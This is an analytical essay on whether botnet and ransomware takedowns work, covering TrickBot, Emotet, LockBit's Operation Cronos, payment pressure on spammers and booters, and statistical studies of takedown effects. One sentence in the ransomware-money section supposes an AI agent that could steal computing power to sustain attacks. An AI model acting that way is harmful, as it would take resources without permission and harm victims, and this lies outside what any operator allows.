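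Richard Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, answered that takedowns had cleaned many victims' computers and taught companies and police to work together. But he said it was not yet clear whether they had reduced the number of botnets. His defence of the work is reasonable, but he does not claim that technical disruption ends botnets.

### TrickBot in 2020

The campaign against TrickBot had far more resources behind it. By 2020 the operators of TrickBot, Dyre's successor, were using more than a million infected machines to help launch ransomware attacks. That September someone began sending those machines a false configuration that would disconnect them from the control servers. The Washington Post later reported that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber unit, had sent it, according to TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts*.

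Microsoft meanwhile obtained court orders against Trickbot's servers. The operators tried to add 59 new ones, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. By October 18 they had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020).

Those impressive figures count servers, and TrickBot's operators could use other people's servers. Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020) reports that on October 14, four days before Microsoft's count, machines infected with another botnet, Emotet, received orders to download TrickBot. CrowdStrike identified almost 10,000 downloads of the false configuration, about one percent of the botnet if the larger estimates of its size are right. It judged the operation only a short-term setback. IBM found that the operators then released a version harder to remove.

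The Americans had a more limited goal. They feared attacks on the November 2020 election, and officials said at the time that they did not expect to dismantle the network for good, according to Gizmodo's *Trickbot strikes back*. The operation may have helped protect the election, but it failed within weeks as a way to end the botnet, because the defenders missed a few servers and left the operators with a partner that could supply new machines.

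The first arrest did not change much either. In February 2021 US authorities arrested Alla Witte, a programmer who had worked on TrickBot, in Miami. The botnet kept running, and nine months later it was installing Emotet on infected machines, as Emotet had earlier installed TrickBot.

### How police took over Emotet

Emotet is the best test of the two views because the botnet returned even after police seized its network and removed the malware from the infected machines.

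Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its operators later used it to break into computers and install malware for other criminals, including the groups behind TrickBot and the Ryuk ransomware. Victims usually received an email with a Word document and a request to enable macros, small programs inside the document. The FBI's investigation began with a school district in North Carolina, whose network was down for about two weeks in 2017 at a cost of more than $1.4 million.

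Emotet ran on several hundred servers around the world, some managing the infected machines, some spreading the malware and some serving the criminal customers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The servers that spread the malware were often ordinary websites that the operators had hacked without the owners' knowledge. Seizing any one group of servers would have left the others working.

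The operators could also afford to replace what they lost. British investigators found that the group had moved $10.5 million through a single virtual-currency platform in two years and had spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure, according to Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021). The $10.5 million is money moved, which may differ from profit, but a group operating on that scale would not have shut down because of the cost of new servers.

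In January 2021, after a two-year investigation led by German and Dutch police, authorities in eight countries took control of the Emotet botnet's infrastructure. Infected machines regularly downloaded new versions of Emotet from its servers. Police who controlled some of those servers replaced the new version with their own file, which the machines installed as a routine update. From then on, those machines contacted the police instead of the operators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Investigators had counted about 1.6 million apparently infected computers over the previous nine months or so.

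The people were much harder to reach. Ukrainian police said they had identified two Ukrainians who took part in the scheme, and released a video of officers raiding a home, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). The police said the pair kept the infrastructure running. Some news reports called this an arrest, but neither Eurojust nor the US Justice Department announced one. Even if both men were taken into custody, the group's leaders remained free.

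### The uninstall and what it added

The police file also contained a removal date, April 25, 2021, when it removed Emotet from the machines still running it. The delay gave organisations three months to check whether Emotet had let in something worse, since the file did nothing about other malware. A company that saw Emotet disappear could still have had TrickBot on its network.

Police went further here than the FBI had with Coreflood. They changed software on machines in many countries without first asking the owners, most of whom did not know their machines were infected. The Justice Department stressed that the operation touched only what the criminals had installed, not the owners' own information. That may satisfy a court, but people must still trust that the police file works properly on every computer that downloads it. The method also works only if police control the servers that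 deliver updates and can produce a file that the malware will accept.

The Avalanche and Coreflood operations left many machines infected, and these still had to be protected from the criminals. After Emotet was removed from its infected machines in April 2021, nobody had to guard them indefinitely, and the operators had nothing to recapture.

### Why Emotet came back

Emotet reappeared in November 2021. Check Point security researchers Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues saw machines infected with TrickBot installing it for the first time since the takedown. TrickBot was now helping Emotet recover, as Emotet had done for TrickBot a year earlier. Each takedown operation had targeted one of the two botnets and left the other in place.

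Supporters of arrests argue that Emotet returned because its leaders were free and could call on an old ally. It is hard to see how it would have returned in the same form if everyone with the code and the contacts had been in prison.

But that would have required catching several people in more than one country, and possibly some of TrickBot's operators as well. Arresting a single leader might have changed nothing if a colleague had a copy of the code. The leaders were as free in February 2021 as in November, so their freedom cannot explain why they waited so long.

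The other reading is that the operation delayed the operators' return by ten months. The uninstall accounts for at most the last seven of those months. Police servers were already keeping the operators out during the first three, and might have continued to do so without it. The best evidence that the clean-up worked is that the operators had to borrow machines from TrickBot to return, which suggests that their old network was no longer of use to them.

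Emotet took ten months to return, while Kelihos.B's operators recovered in less than a day and TrickBot's in a few weeks. The leaders of all three groups were still free, so the design of the operations could plausibly explain the difference. Police took over Emotet's whole infrastructure and then removed the malware from infected computers, whereas the campaign against TrickBot left some servers running. But Emotet's operators had also taken long breaks before, and they may have chosen to stay inactive after a raid in Ukraine.

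The takedown failed the twelve-month test by about two months. Someone who cares about total harm might still call it worth doing, because it put one of the largest suppliers to ransomware gangs out of business for about ten months.

Emotet sent large amounts of spam again in 2022, but its campaigns became less regular. That year Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet, and Emotet had relied on those macros for years. The operators tried other file types and ran their last big campaigns in spring 2023. The timing suggests that changing a widely used product did lasting damage to Emotet, although the group may also have lost customers to competitors.

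In mid-2024, police had still not caught Emotet's suspected leader, known as "Odd". The investigators behind Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware of this kind, appealed for information about the suspect that year, when the botnet had already been quiet for about a year.

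## The case that trust and money are the weak points

Emotet's operators recovered because they still had a partner, TrickBot, with infected machines to spare. Supporters of a third view of takedowns see botnets and ransomware gangs as businesses that need such partners, as well as customers and a way to get paid. They expect a gang to fail when its partners stop trusting it or the money stops arriving, regardless of who is in jail.

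Police attacked trust most openly in the case of LockBit, at times the world's most prolific ransomware group. Card networks and PayPal put pressure on the income of spammers and booters without needing to know who the operators were.

### How LockBit made its money

LockBit began in September 2019 and leased its ransomware to affiliates. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* describes how the administrator and affiliates divided the work. The administrator supplied the ransomware and a "control panel", an online dashboard with the tools affiliates needed for an attack. If a victim refused to pay, the group published the stolen files on a "leak site" that the administrator maintained. The affiliate kept 80% of each ransom and the administrator took 20%. Prosecutors allege that the group attacked more than 2,500 victims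 and collected at least $500 million in ransoms, of which the administrator received at least $100 million.

The business depended on victims and affiliates trusting the gang. Victims paid because they expected the gang to provide a working decryption key and delete its copies of their files. Affiliates paid to join because they expected reliable tools and anonymity. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) notes that large gangs invest in working decryption tools because their income depends on victims believing that payment will get their data back.

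LockBit looked after its reputation in public. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the administrator, who called himself LockBitSupp, apologised, provided a free decryption tool and announced that he had expelled the affiliate. But he had not expelled the affiliate, who went on to build 127 more attacks and collect several ransoms, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

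The National Crime Agency (NCA), which led the British investigation, identified 194 LockBit affiliates. Of these, 119 had negotiated with victims, but 39 of the 119 appear never to have received a ransom. So only about 80 affiliates seem to have earned anything, although the others had paid thousands to join. The successful ones could easily leave, since LockBit recruited people who worked with several ransomware groups at once, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024).

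Arrests of affiliates had not stopped LockBit. US prosecutors charged Mikhail Vasiliev in November 2022 and Ruslan Astamirov in June 2023, and both were in custody by February 2024. Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates used LockBit's services to build more than 7,000 attacks, and before the police operation the group accounted for 20–30% of victims named on leak sites. Supporters of arrests can fairly reply that Vasiliev and Astamirov were customers, and that police had not yet caught the person in charge.

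### Operation Cronos

European coordination of the LockBit case began in April 2022 at the request of the French authorities, according to Holyrood. The NCA then worked with the FBI and other forces in a taskforce called Operation Cronos, and secretly got inside LockBit's network. On February 20, 2024, the NCA announced that it controlled the group's leak site, its source code and the system affiliates used to build attacks.

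The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* lists the other measures. Police seized the servers behind Stealbit, LockBit's tool for copying victims' files, and took down 28 of its affiliates' servers. They also arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, in action coordinated by Europol. US prosecutors unsealed indictments against two Russians, Artur Sungatov and Ivan Kondratyev, who were not in custody. The taskforce also obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys, which let some victims recover their files without paying.

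After seizing LockBit's leak site, the NCA kept it running and posted new information about the group there every day for a week, whereas a conventional takedown would have ended with a seizure notice. Police exposed affiliates on the site, which showed them that LockBit had not kept them anonymous. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) says this was a deliberate attempt to turn nearly 200 affiliates against the group. The seized servers also held data from victims who had paid to have it deleted, so future victims could see that paying LockBit did not guarantee deletion.

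Jean-Philippe Lecouffe of Europol described the operation as a blow "not only to their operations but to their reputation", according to Fortune (2024).

### Naming Dmitry Khoroshev

LockBitSupp was so confident of his anonymity that he offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. On May 7, 2024, the British, American and Australian governments said he was Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from Voronezh, Russia. US prosecutors unsealed a 26-count indictment against him, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest, but police have not arrested him.

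Naming a suspect can damage his business even if police cannot reach him. The US Department of the Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) announced sanctions on Khoroshev the same day. If a fifth of every ransom goes to a person under sanctions, an American victim who pays LockBit may be breaking the law. An affiliate who wants to be paid then has a good reason to use another gang's ransomware.

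Prosecutors also alleged that after the February seizure, Khoroshev contacted the police and offered his services in exchange for the identities of his competitors. According to a statement from the US Department of Justice, he said, "Give me the names of my enemies." No court has tested this claim, but it would probably have worried affiliates who also worked for those competitors.

Police kept identifying people lower in the LockBit operation. Later in 2024 the authorities said that Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, an alleged member of the Russian crime group Evil Corp, was the affiliate "Beverley", who had made more than 60 versions of the ransomware. SecurityWeek reports that the US charges against him concerned a different ransomware program. Israeli police had arrested an alleged LockBit developer, Rostislav Panev, in August 2024, and Israel extradited him to the United States in March 2025.

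### Did the affiliates leave out of distrust or fear?

By May 2024 the NCA counted 69 active LockBit affiliates. It said the group's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February and the remaining attackers seemed less skilled. These figures come from the agency that ran the operation. The count of 69 is also not quite comparable with the earlier 194, because it covers less than three months, while the 194 includes everyone the NCA had identified up to February. Even so, a difference in how affiliates were counted can't easily explain a 73% fall in attacks.

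The loss of servers doesn't explain it well. LockBit quickly returned with a new leak site, as Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, points out, so the group still had the equipment to continue. It seems to have lacked people willing to use that equipment. The NCA found that LockBit was filling the new site with victims from before the seizure and with attacks carried out using other gangs' ransomware, which would make sense if it was trying to persuade affiliates that it was still busy.

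It is hard to tell whether affiliates stopped trusting LockBit or became afraid of the police, who now had their account records. The two motives overlap, because criminals have little need for anonymity if nobody is looking for them. Police could damage LockBit by exposing its affiliates partly because some affiliates elsewhere had already gone to jail. If so, an attack on trust can work without arresting the leader, but it may not work where nobody expects to be arrested.

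### LockBit after Cronos

In May 2025 unknown attackers broke into LockBit's affiliate panel, defaced it and leaked its database. Arete, a company that responds to ransomware attacks, found that the database listed 75 users with access to the panel, passwords stored in plain text, and nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses. No police force claimed responsibility. It was the second time in 15 months that LockBit had failed to protect its affiliates' records.

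That September LockBit launched version 5.0 on RAMP, a criminal forum, and asked new affiliates for a Bitcoin deposit of about $500. Earlier affiliates had paid thousands, so the lower price may mean the group could no longer be selective. Check Point Research wrote in *The State of Ransomware* (2025) that the launch might draw affiliates back to a single large brand.

LockBit's victim count supported that view for only a few months. It rose from 79 in the last quarter of 2025 to 163 in the first quarter of 2026, which put the group in fourth place. That was still less than 8% of all victims on leak sites, and more than half of LockBit's victims that quarter appeared in January, probably because affiliates had saved up access to networks before the launch. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the count then fell each quarter and that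 LockBit had dropped out of the top ten by the third quarter. The article cites researchers who suggest that affiliates had settled into partnerships with rival gangs and chose not to return.

RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page that tracks LockBit's leak site, listed 336 posts by August 22, 2026, including 18 in the previous 30 days. Yet SC Media described LockBit as "dismantled" in July. *How the FBI Broke LockBit by Breaking Its Word to Criminals* (2026) in effect did the same. It says the gang fell because police made its partners stop trusting it, and it attributes this account to an FBI cyber official.

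Both accounts can be accurate because they describe different things. SC Media's dates for LockBit, 2020 to 2024, refer to the dominant service with almost 200 affiliates, which has not existed since Operation Cronos. RansomLook tracks the name, the site and whoever now uses them, and it still connects LockBitSupp with the group. The posts are also only claims, and Check Point Research warns that some from 2026 may be recycled or invented, as many were in 2024.

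Cronos failed the twelve-month test, since LockBit was back almost at once under the same leader. Supporters of arrests can reasonably argue that LockBit reached version 5.0 only because Khoroshev was still free. But two and a half years after Cronos, he was still far short of his former market share, which is a better result than most of the arrests of operators described earlier achieved.

### Where the attacks went

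LockBit's losses did not make ransomware rarer. Gangs named 977 victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2024, when Cronos took place. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* reports 2,122 victims for the first quarter of 2026 and 2,139 for the second. The third quarter of 2026 had 2,830, the highest quarterly total on record.

Leak sites mostly name victims who have not paid, so their totals can rise without more attacks if more victims refuse to pay. The totals also can't show how many attacks there would have been if LockBit had stayed strong. But a nearly threefold increase is too large to dismiss, and researchers can trace some of the people involved. *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos said Qilin, a rival service, was the main beneficiary of the police operations. Qilin offered affiliates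 high payouts and mature infrastructure just as LockBit and two other large programmes, ALPHV and RansomHub, were collapsing. Experienced affiliates moved to Qilin, and its victim count rose sharply.

Distrust between gangs and their affiliates, which the third view recommends encouraging, can produce new gangs. An affiliate who called himself Hastalamuerte had worked with LockBit and others before joining Qilin, then left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. He founded The Gentlemen, which had access to some 14,700 network devices that someone had already broken into. The new gang named 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026, three more than LockBit.

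The security company Black Kite counted 146 active ransomware groups in June 2026, up from 105 a year earlier, as Palmer reported in *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026). The average group now lasts 4.9 months, compared with more than a year in 2024. Groups that disappear this quickly have little reputation for police to destroy and less reason to treat victims honestly. The Obscura gang used ransomware with a bug that permanently ruins any file larger than a gigabyte, even if the victim pays.

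LockBit's own attacks also shifted to other countries. Americans once made up more than half of its victims, but only 21% in the first quarter of 2026. Italy, Brazil and Turkey now account for a larger share than before, so Brazilian companies did not benefit much from Operation Cronos. Check Point Research suspects that the administrator is steering affiliates away from countries that pursue him, though he may simply have recruited affiliates from other places.

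Police have also gone after the places where gangs recruit. In January 2026 the FBI seized RAMP, which ZeroFox's *FBI Seizes Dark Web Forum RAMP* (2026) describes as the only known dark web forum that allowed ransomware services. ZeroFox expected a slight short-term fall in attacks. Named victims fell from 732 in January to 684 in February, then rose to 706 in March, so any effect was small.

Other gangs don't recruit affiliates. Play, which named 121 victims in that quarter, is a closed group, so it has no affiliates to scare away. Attacking trust works only against a gang that depends on partners who are free to leave.

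### Spammers and their banks

Payment interventions instead target spam sellers' need for a bank that accepts card payments. A spammer could replace a blocked domain name in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank meant finding another willing to take a risky customer, and the old bank might hold back some of the money already earned. This is why there was so much interest in the 2011 finding that a handful of banks handled nearly all spam orders.

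Visa tightened its rules that year for banks that served high-risk sellers, including online pharmacies. Trademark owners began to use the card networks' complaint procedures, and McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied the results in *Priceless* (2012). The owners bought counterfeits of their own products from spam-advertised shops, identified the sellers' banks from the card transactions, and complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the accounts. Some sellers could no longer take cards. Others screened customers to keep out test buyers, or dropped the brands whose owners complained.

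Nobody had to find the spammer or clean any infected computers. The campaign may also help explain why Rustock's operators never rebuilt their botnet. They lost it in March 2011, shortly before it became harder to sell counterfeit medicines by card. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence about what they decided or why.

The method worked because spammers sold something to ordinary people who wanted to pay by card. It would not have worked against the GozNym ring, which took money directly from victims' bank accounts. The ring's equivalent weak point was its launderers' accounts.

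### Booters and PayPal

Booters also depended on ordinary customers, who found PayPal convenient. Before the 2017 closures, Karami, Park and McCoy worked with PayPal on a similar campaign, which they describe in *Stress Testing the Booters* (2016). They identified the accounts where booters received money and reported them to PayPal, which could then restrict them.

A booter could open another PayPal account, but it had to keep doing so, and it risked losing the money in the old one. Booters that took cryptocurrency avoided that problem but lost customers who didn't know how to buy it or didn't want to make the effort. This probably explains why revenue fell so much after the 2017 closures even though booters could still get paid.

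The booters survived, and PayPal had much less influence over them once they moved to cryptocurrency. The same intervention would probably achieve less today because more people know how to use cryptocurrency. Police seized booter websites in later years, and researchers could measure the effects on the attacks themselves.

### The money behind ransomware

Ransomware gangs are harder to cut off because their victims pay in cryptocurrency, and no single bank or company has to approve the transfer. But the gangs still have to convert it into money they can spend. *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FBI, Europol and other agencies seized the domain of AudiA6, a service that laundered cryptocurrency for criminals, and arrested suspects. A laundering service is a chokepoint only while criminals lack a good alternative,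 and it is too early to know whether AudiA6's customers found one.

Victims can also stop the money by refusing to pay. They have good reason to refuse, since evidence from the LockBit servers proved that a ransom does not buy deletion of stolen data. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) makes a similar case from a later leak. Check Point Research reported that payment rates had fallen to historic lows by early 2026, and thought the decline might drive out gangs too small to stay profitable.

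The opposite happened over the next six months. The ten largest groups' share of named victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third. In that third quarter, 117 groups named at least one victim, and 42 of them were new. Ransomware may still be cheap enough to run that a few payments cover the costs. Finkelstein, a Check Point researcher quoted by Maundrill, says AI tools now let affiliates work with less technical knowledge, which would lower those costs further. Or the new groups may not yet know how few victims pay, in which case many of them will soon give up.

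Refusing to pay also has no effect on an attacker who doesn't want the ransom. Spammers and booter operators were vulnerable because they wanted income and had to collect it through a bank or PayPal. Ransomware gangs also want income but have more ways to collect it. A saboteur needs only enough money to keep the operation running, and an AI agent that could steal its computing power might not need any.

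## What statistical studies of takedowns found

The history of one botnet or gang can show whether it came back, but not what would have happened if the police had left it alone. Spam and denial-of-service attacks also rise and fall for other reasons, such as better email filters and school holidays. Four teams of researchers have therefore measured criminal activity before and after takedowns, and three of them used statistical models to estimate how much activity there would have been without the takedowns. Their results are evidence against the claim that arrests are decisive, although most other kinds of takedown were not much more effective.

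The three models measure whole markets, such as all spam or all booter attacks, so they can't show whether a particular botnet or service came back. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues separate effects on one criminal group from effects on the wider ecosystem. The twelve-month test applies to the group, but the models mostly describe the ecosystem, and only for a few weeks.

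### How to measure a takedown's effect on spam

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 127 billion spam messages sent from 260 internet providers in 60 countries over a decade. The messages had all arrived at a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. For each provider, the researchers divided the number of IP addresses sending spam by the number of customers, and called the result "wickedness".

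Wickedness was usually stable from week to week, but it sometimes jumped. At one Pakistani provider, it rose more than 800-fold in one week in April 2011. If a jump like that happens to follow a takedown, a simple before-and-after comparison will make the takedown appear to have caused it.

The best guide to a provider's wickedness in any week was its wickedness the week before. The researchers' model starts from that figure and makes smaller adjustments for things like national income and the provider's position in the internet. It then adds a separate term for the week of each takedown and for each of the six weeks after it:

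ln(wickedness this week) = b × ln(wickedness last week) + other factors + takedown terms

The coefficient on each takedown term, β, estimates how much spam that week differed from what the rest of the model predicted. Because the model uses logarithms, the percentage change for one week is exp(β) − 1. The cumulative change is exp(β₀ + β₁ + … + β₆) − 1, where β₀ is the coefficient for the week of the takedown. The researchers treated statistically insignificant coefficients as zero.

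Suppose the seven coefficients for a takedown are −0.20, −0.10, 0, +0.05, +0.15, +0.10 and +0.08. In the week of the takedown, spam is 18% lower than expected, because exp(−0.20) − 1 = −0.18. A week later the running sum is −0.30, and spam is 26% lower than expected. The later increases bring the sum back to zero at the sixth coefficient. The full sum is +0.08, so the cumulative change is exp(0.08) − 1, an increase of about 8%.

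Each week's prediction starts from the previous week's level, so the cumulative figure describes how much spam there was at the end of the period, not the total sent during it. The imaginary takedown led to five weeks with less spam than expected, yet it would count as an 8% increase. A takedown with a bad six-week figure may still have done some good.

### Twelve takedowns, one of them an arrest alone

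Edwards and colleagues applied this method to 12 events between 2008 and 2013. When two events came less than six weeks apart, the model could not separate their effects, so the entry for the later one covers both.

| Event | Method | Change in first week | Change at six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo (2008) | Communications disruption | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa (2009) | Takeover of control servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
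| Waledac (2010) | Communications disruption | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com (2010) | Voluntary closure | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, with Spamit.com (2010) | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock (2011) | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, with Rustock (2011) | Communications disruption | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos (2011) | Communications disruption | +6.4% | +31.6% |
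| Kelihos.B (2012) | Communications disruption | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Carberp (2012) | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, with Carberp (2012) | Communications disruption | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut (2013) | Communications disruption | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Spam fell in the first week after six of the 12 events. At six weeks it was lower after only three, including Waledac, where the fall was small and had not appeared at first. Six of the seven events that relied on cutting communications ended with more spam than expected.

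Only one event consisted of an arrest alone. Russian authorities arrested a suspect in the Carberp case in June 2012, and spam rose by 21% in the first week. It is hard to see how an arrest could have caused that, and a general spike in the data in mid-2012 is a more likely explanation. The six-week figure of +9.0% also includes the period after the Grum takedown, which came four weeks after the arrest. The result is not evidence that arrests reduce spam, and it is only weak evidence that they increase it.

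Police or court officers physically seized servers in the two takedowns with the best results, Bredolab and Rustock. Edwards and colleagues think this is notable but warn that other factors may explain the results. Spamit.com, a pharmacy spam business, had closed four weeks before the Bredolab operation, so some of the 17.2% fall may be due to that closure. The Rustock result is also less certain, because the combined figure for Rustock and Coreflood, which runs to late May 2011, shows a 13.8% increase.

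All the messages came from one trap, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have caught only a few unsophisticated gangs. Other observers saw spam fall by as much as two-thirds after McColo's closure, far more than the 17.4% here. The model finds only correlations, so it doesn't show that taking down Virut caused spam to double.

Spam declined over the decade, but Edwards and colleagues doubt that takedowns were the main reason. When they used the model to estimate when the behaviour of spam changed most, the dates were December 2010 and June 2012. They connect the first with better filtering by email providers and the second with Visa's pressure on the banks that served spammers, which had begun to cause trouble for sellers some months earlier. Both explanations are guesses from the timing, though the one about banks fits what trademark owners found when they complained to the card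 networks.

The findings of Edwards and colleagues also conflict with those of Nadji and colleagues, who recommended taking down the domain names of a large share of botnets. Edwards and colleagues point out that the earlier work covered only about two weeks after each takedown, and the McColo, Grum and Virut operations would all have looked successful at first.

### Booter operators and the 45 arrests

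Booter attacks are easier to measure than most crimes. Many booters send small requests with a forged return address to badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs honeypots, servers that look usable for these attacks but do not pass the traffic on. When a booter tries to use one, the researchers can record the attack and the victim's country.

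Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, used these records to study police action between June 2016 and January 2019. They modelled the weekly number of attacks, allowing for the upward trend and the time of year. They looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction, and found that each significant fall coincided with action by the police or courts. This method is good at finding falls but would miss any case in which police action led to more attacks worldwide.

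Police made 45 arrests in five campaigns during this period. Three of the campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, coincided with no significant change in attacks. This is probably the best statistical evidence against the effectiveness of arrests, but it is weaker than it appears because 34 of the 38 arrests came from one campaign, Operation Tarpit, in December 2016.

The number of attacks was already unusually low when Tarpit began. About five weeks earlier, the forum HackForums had closed the section where booters advertised, and the researchers attribute 13 weeks of reduced attacks to that closure. If Tarpit also reduced attacks, its effect would have been hard to separate from the closure's in the model. The other two campaigns, against the booters vDOS and Lizardstresser, involved two arrests each.

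Interviews and chat messages suggest a plausible reason for the lack of effect, which is that booter operators did not think an arrest had anything to do with them. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and smaller ones thought the police would not bother with them. Operators also tended to assume that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they would avoid.

The arrest of four people linked to Webstresser had a clearer effect. The paper's text dates the arrests to April 2016, but its tables give April 24, 2018, which must be right because the study period began in June 2016. Attacks fell by 25% for two weeks according to the text, or by 21% for three weeks according to the tables, before the market recovered. In the Netherlands, attacks more than doubled, which Collier and colleagues suspect was retaliation against the Dutch police.

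Webstresser was also an unusual target, because booter users considered it the most popular service at the time and many smaller booters resold its attack capacity. When police closed it, those booters lost their supplier, and Webstresser's own customers lost their accounts and any money in them. The fall in attacks may therefore have resulted from the loss of the service and owed little to the detention of four people.

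Sentencing offenders had no consistent effect either. The study's largest fall in attacks, 40% for eight weeks, began in late October 2018, around the time of a sentencing in the case of Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices. But longer sentences were not associated with larger falls, and the researchers suspect that some large booters had closed temporarily for unrelated reasons. If they are right, attacks can fall by 40% without police action, and similar coincidences could have inflated the other estimates.

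### Going after many services at once

The FBI took over 15 domains belonging to eight working booters just before Christmas 2018, and arrested three people. Attacks fell by about a third for around ten weeks. The paper's text gives the drop as 39%, but this seems to be the model's unconverted coefficient, −0.393. Converting it gives exp(−0.393) − 1, or about −32%, which matches the paper's tables.

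Collier and colleagues attribute this result to pressure on server managers. Several of these managers, who were hard to replace, quit after the seizures, and one told the researchers that the tedious work was no longer worth the risk. Only about ten of some 50 active booters carried out many attacks, and smaller booters often depended on them. One operator of a booter said that other sites supplied 70% of its attack power.

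This success can't be credited to technical disruption alone. The FBI announced charges along with the seizures, and an agent told the researchers that the aim was to put pressure on the operators. The manager who quit did so because of the risk. Seizing many sites seems to have deterred people whom earlier arrests had not, perhaps because it affected so many of them directly.

The closure of the booter section on HackForums is better evidence for disruption without arrests. US authorities warned the forum's administrator about the legal consequences of hosting booter adverts, and the administrator removed the section. Attacks fell by about 30%, and the drop lasted longer than after any other action in the study. Booters had to look for customers in small groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, and no single marketplace replaced the HackForums section.

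Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation, the campaign that began in December 2022, and had better data. They used two networks of honeypots, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the attack totals that booters published on their websites. Booters have a reason to exaggerate these totals, but APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023) reports that researchers were able to check them against actual attacks.

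All four sources recorded a significant fall after the December seizures. The model's coefficients imply falls of 13% in the booters' own totals, 16% in NETSCOUT's alerts for the type of attack booters usually sell, and 39% and 43% at the two honeypot networks. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 39% fall runs from 3% to 62%.

Christmas makes the result harder to interpret. In December 2021, without any takedown, attacks fell by about 37% at one honeypot network and 18% in NETSCOUT's alerts, about as much as they did a year later, when the seizures took place. The other two sources showed no significant fall in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect, but Vu and colleagues treat their estimate of that effect as an upper limit. The fall after the seizures lasted at most about six weeks. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* notes that in some cases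 attacks then rose above their earlier level.

In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. None of the four sources showed a significant change. The operators who had come back after December were presumably the most committed, and they were also better prepared. Those nine booters typically had their sites running on a new domain an hour after registering it.

The police also tried to reach customers directly. From December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. This comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison in Britain alone. But the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped, according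 to Vu and colleagues, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

Police have since expanded this approach. In April 2026 they sent warnings to more than 75,000 people, closed 53 domains and arrested four suspects, according to ThaiCERT's *Operation PowerOFF Identifies Over 75,000 DDoS Users, Shuts Down 53 Illegal Domains* (2026). These totals count police actions and do not show whether attacks fell.

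### Where the spam and the customers went

Edwards and colleagues also ran their model separately for different regions. Six weeks after the Carberp arrest, spam had fallen in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, but had risen in most other places. After the Grum takedown, it fell in South America and rose elsewhere. In the Czech Republic, wickedness nearly doubled in the six weeks after the Bredolab operation, although it fell worldwide. The researchers suggest that botnets may infect new machines elsewhere when they lose machines in one region. But they did not follow individual botnets, so they can't show that the same criminals were responsible for the falls and the rises.

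Booter customers' movements are easier to track because Vu and colleagues controlled the page shown to visitors to seized sites. Visits came from about 653,000 internet addresses, a quarter of which were used to visit more than one seized site, so many customers evidently already knew several booters. The sites that reopened still attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most had nearly the same name.

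Attacks recovered anyway, so existing or new customers must have found other ways to launch them. After the 2018 seizures, they moved to one large booter that the FBI had left alone, which soon accounted for more than 60% of the attacks that booters reported. In 2022, the growth came from new, small services, and the two largest booters survived but did not take over the market of those that police had seized. Removing half of the known booters can therefore leave about as many attacks, sold by a different set of services.

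Criminals can also keep the same operation running on different servers. Ife and colleagues tracked the servers that distributed Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre. Dorkbot used fewer servers for a short time after the sinkhole and seizure of December 2015, but downloads of the malware hardly changed. It relied mainly on one server at a time, and over the year its main server moved from Germany to Poland, France and the Netherlands. The move to Poland came three weeks before the takedown, so the operators may have been moving servers routinely rather than reacting to the police.

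Dridex grew during the sinkhole campaign against it, and made more use of servers in the United States, whose authorities were leading the campaign. Ife and colleagues call this "defiance", a criminological term for responding to punishment by offending more. Another explanation they offer is that the sinkhole may have covered the servers that controlled infected machines, whereas their data came from the servers that spread the malware. In that case, the growth of Dridex is weak evidence of whether the sinkhole worked.

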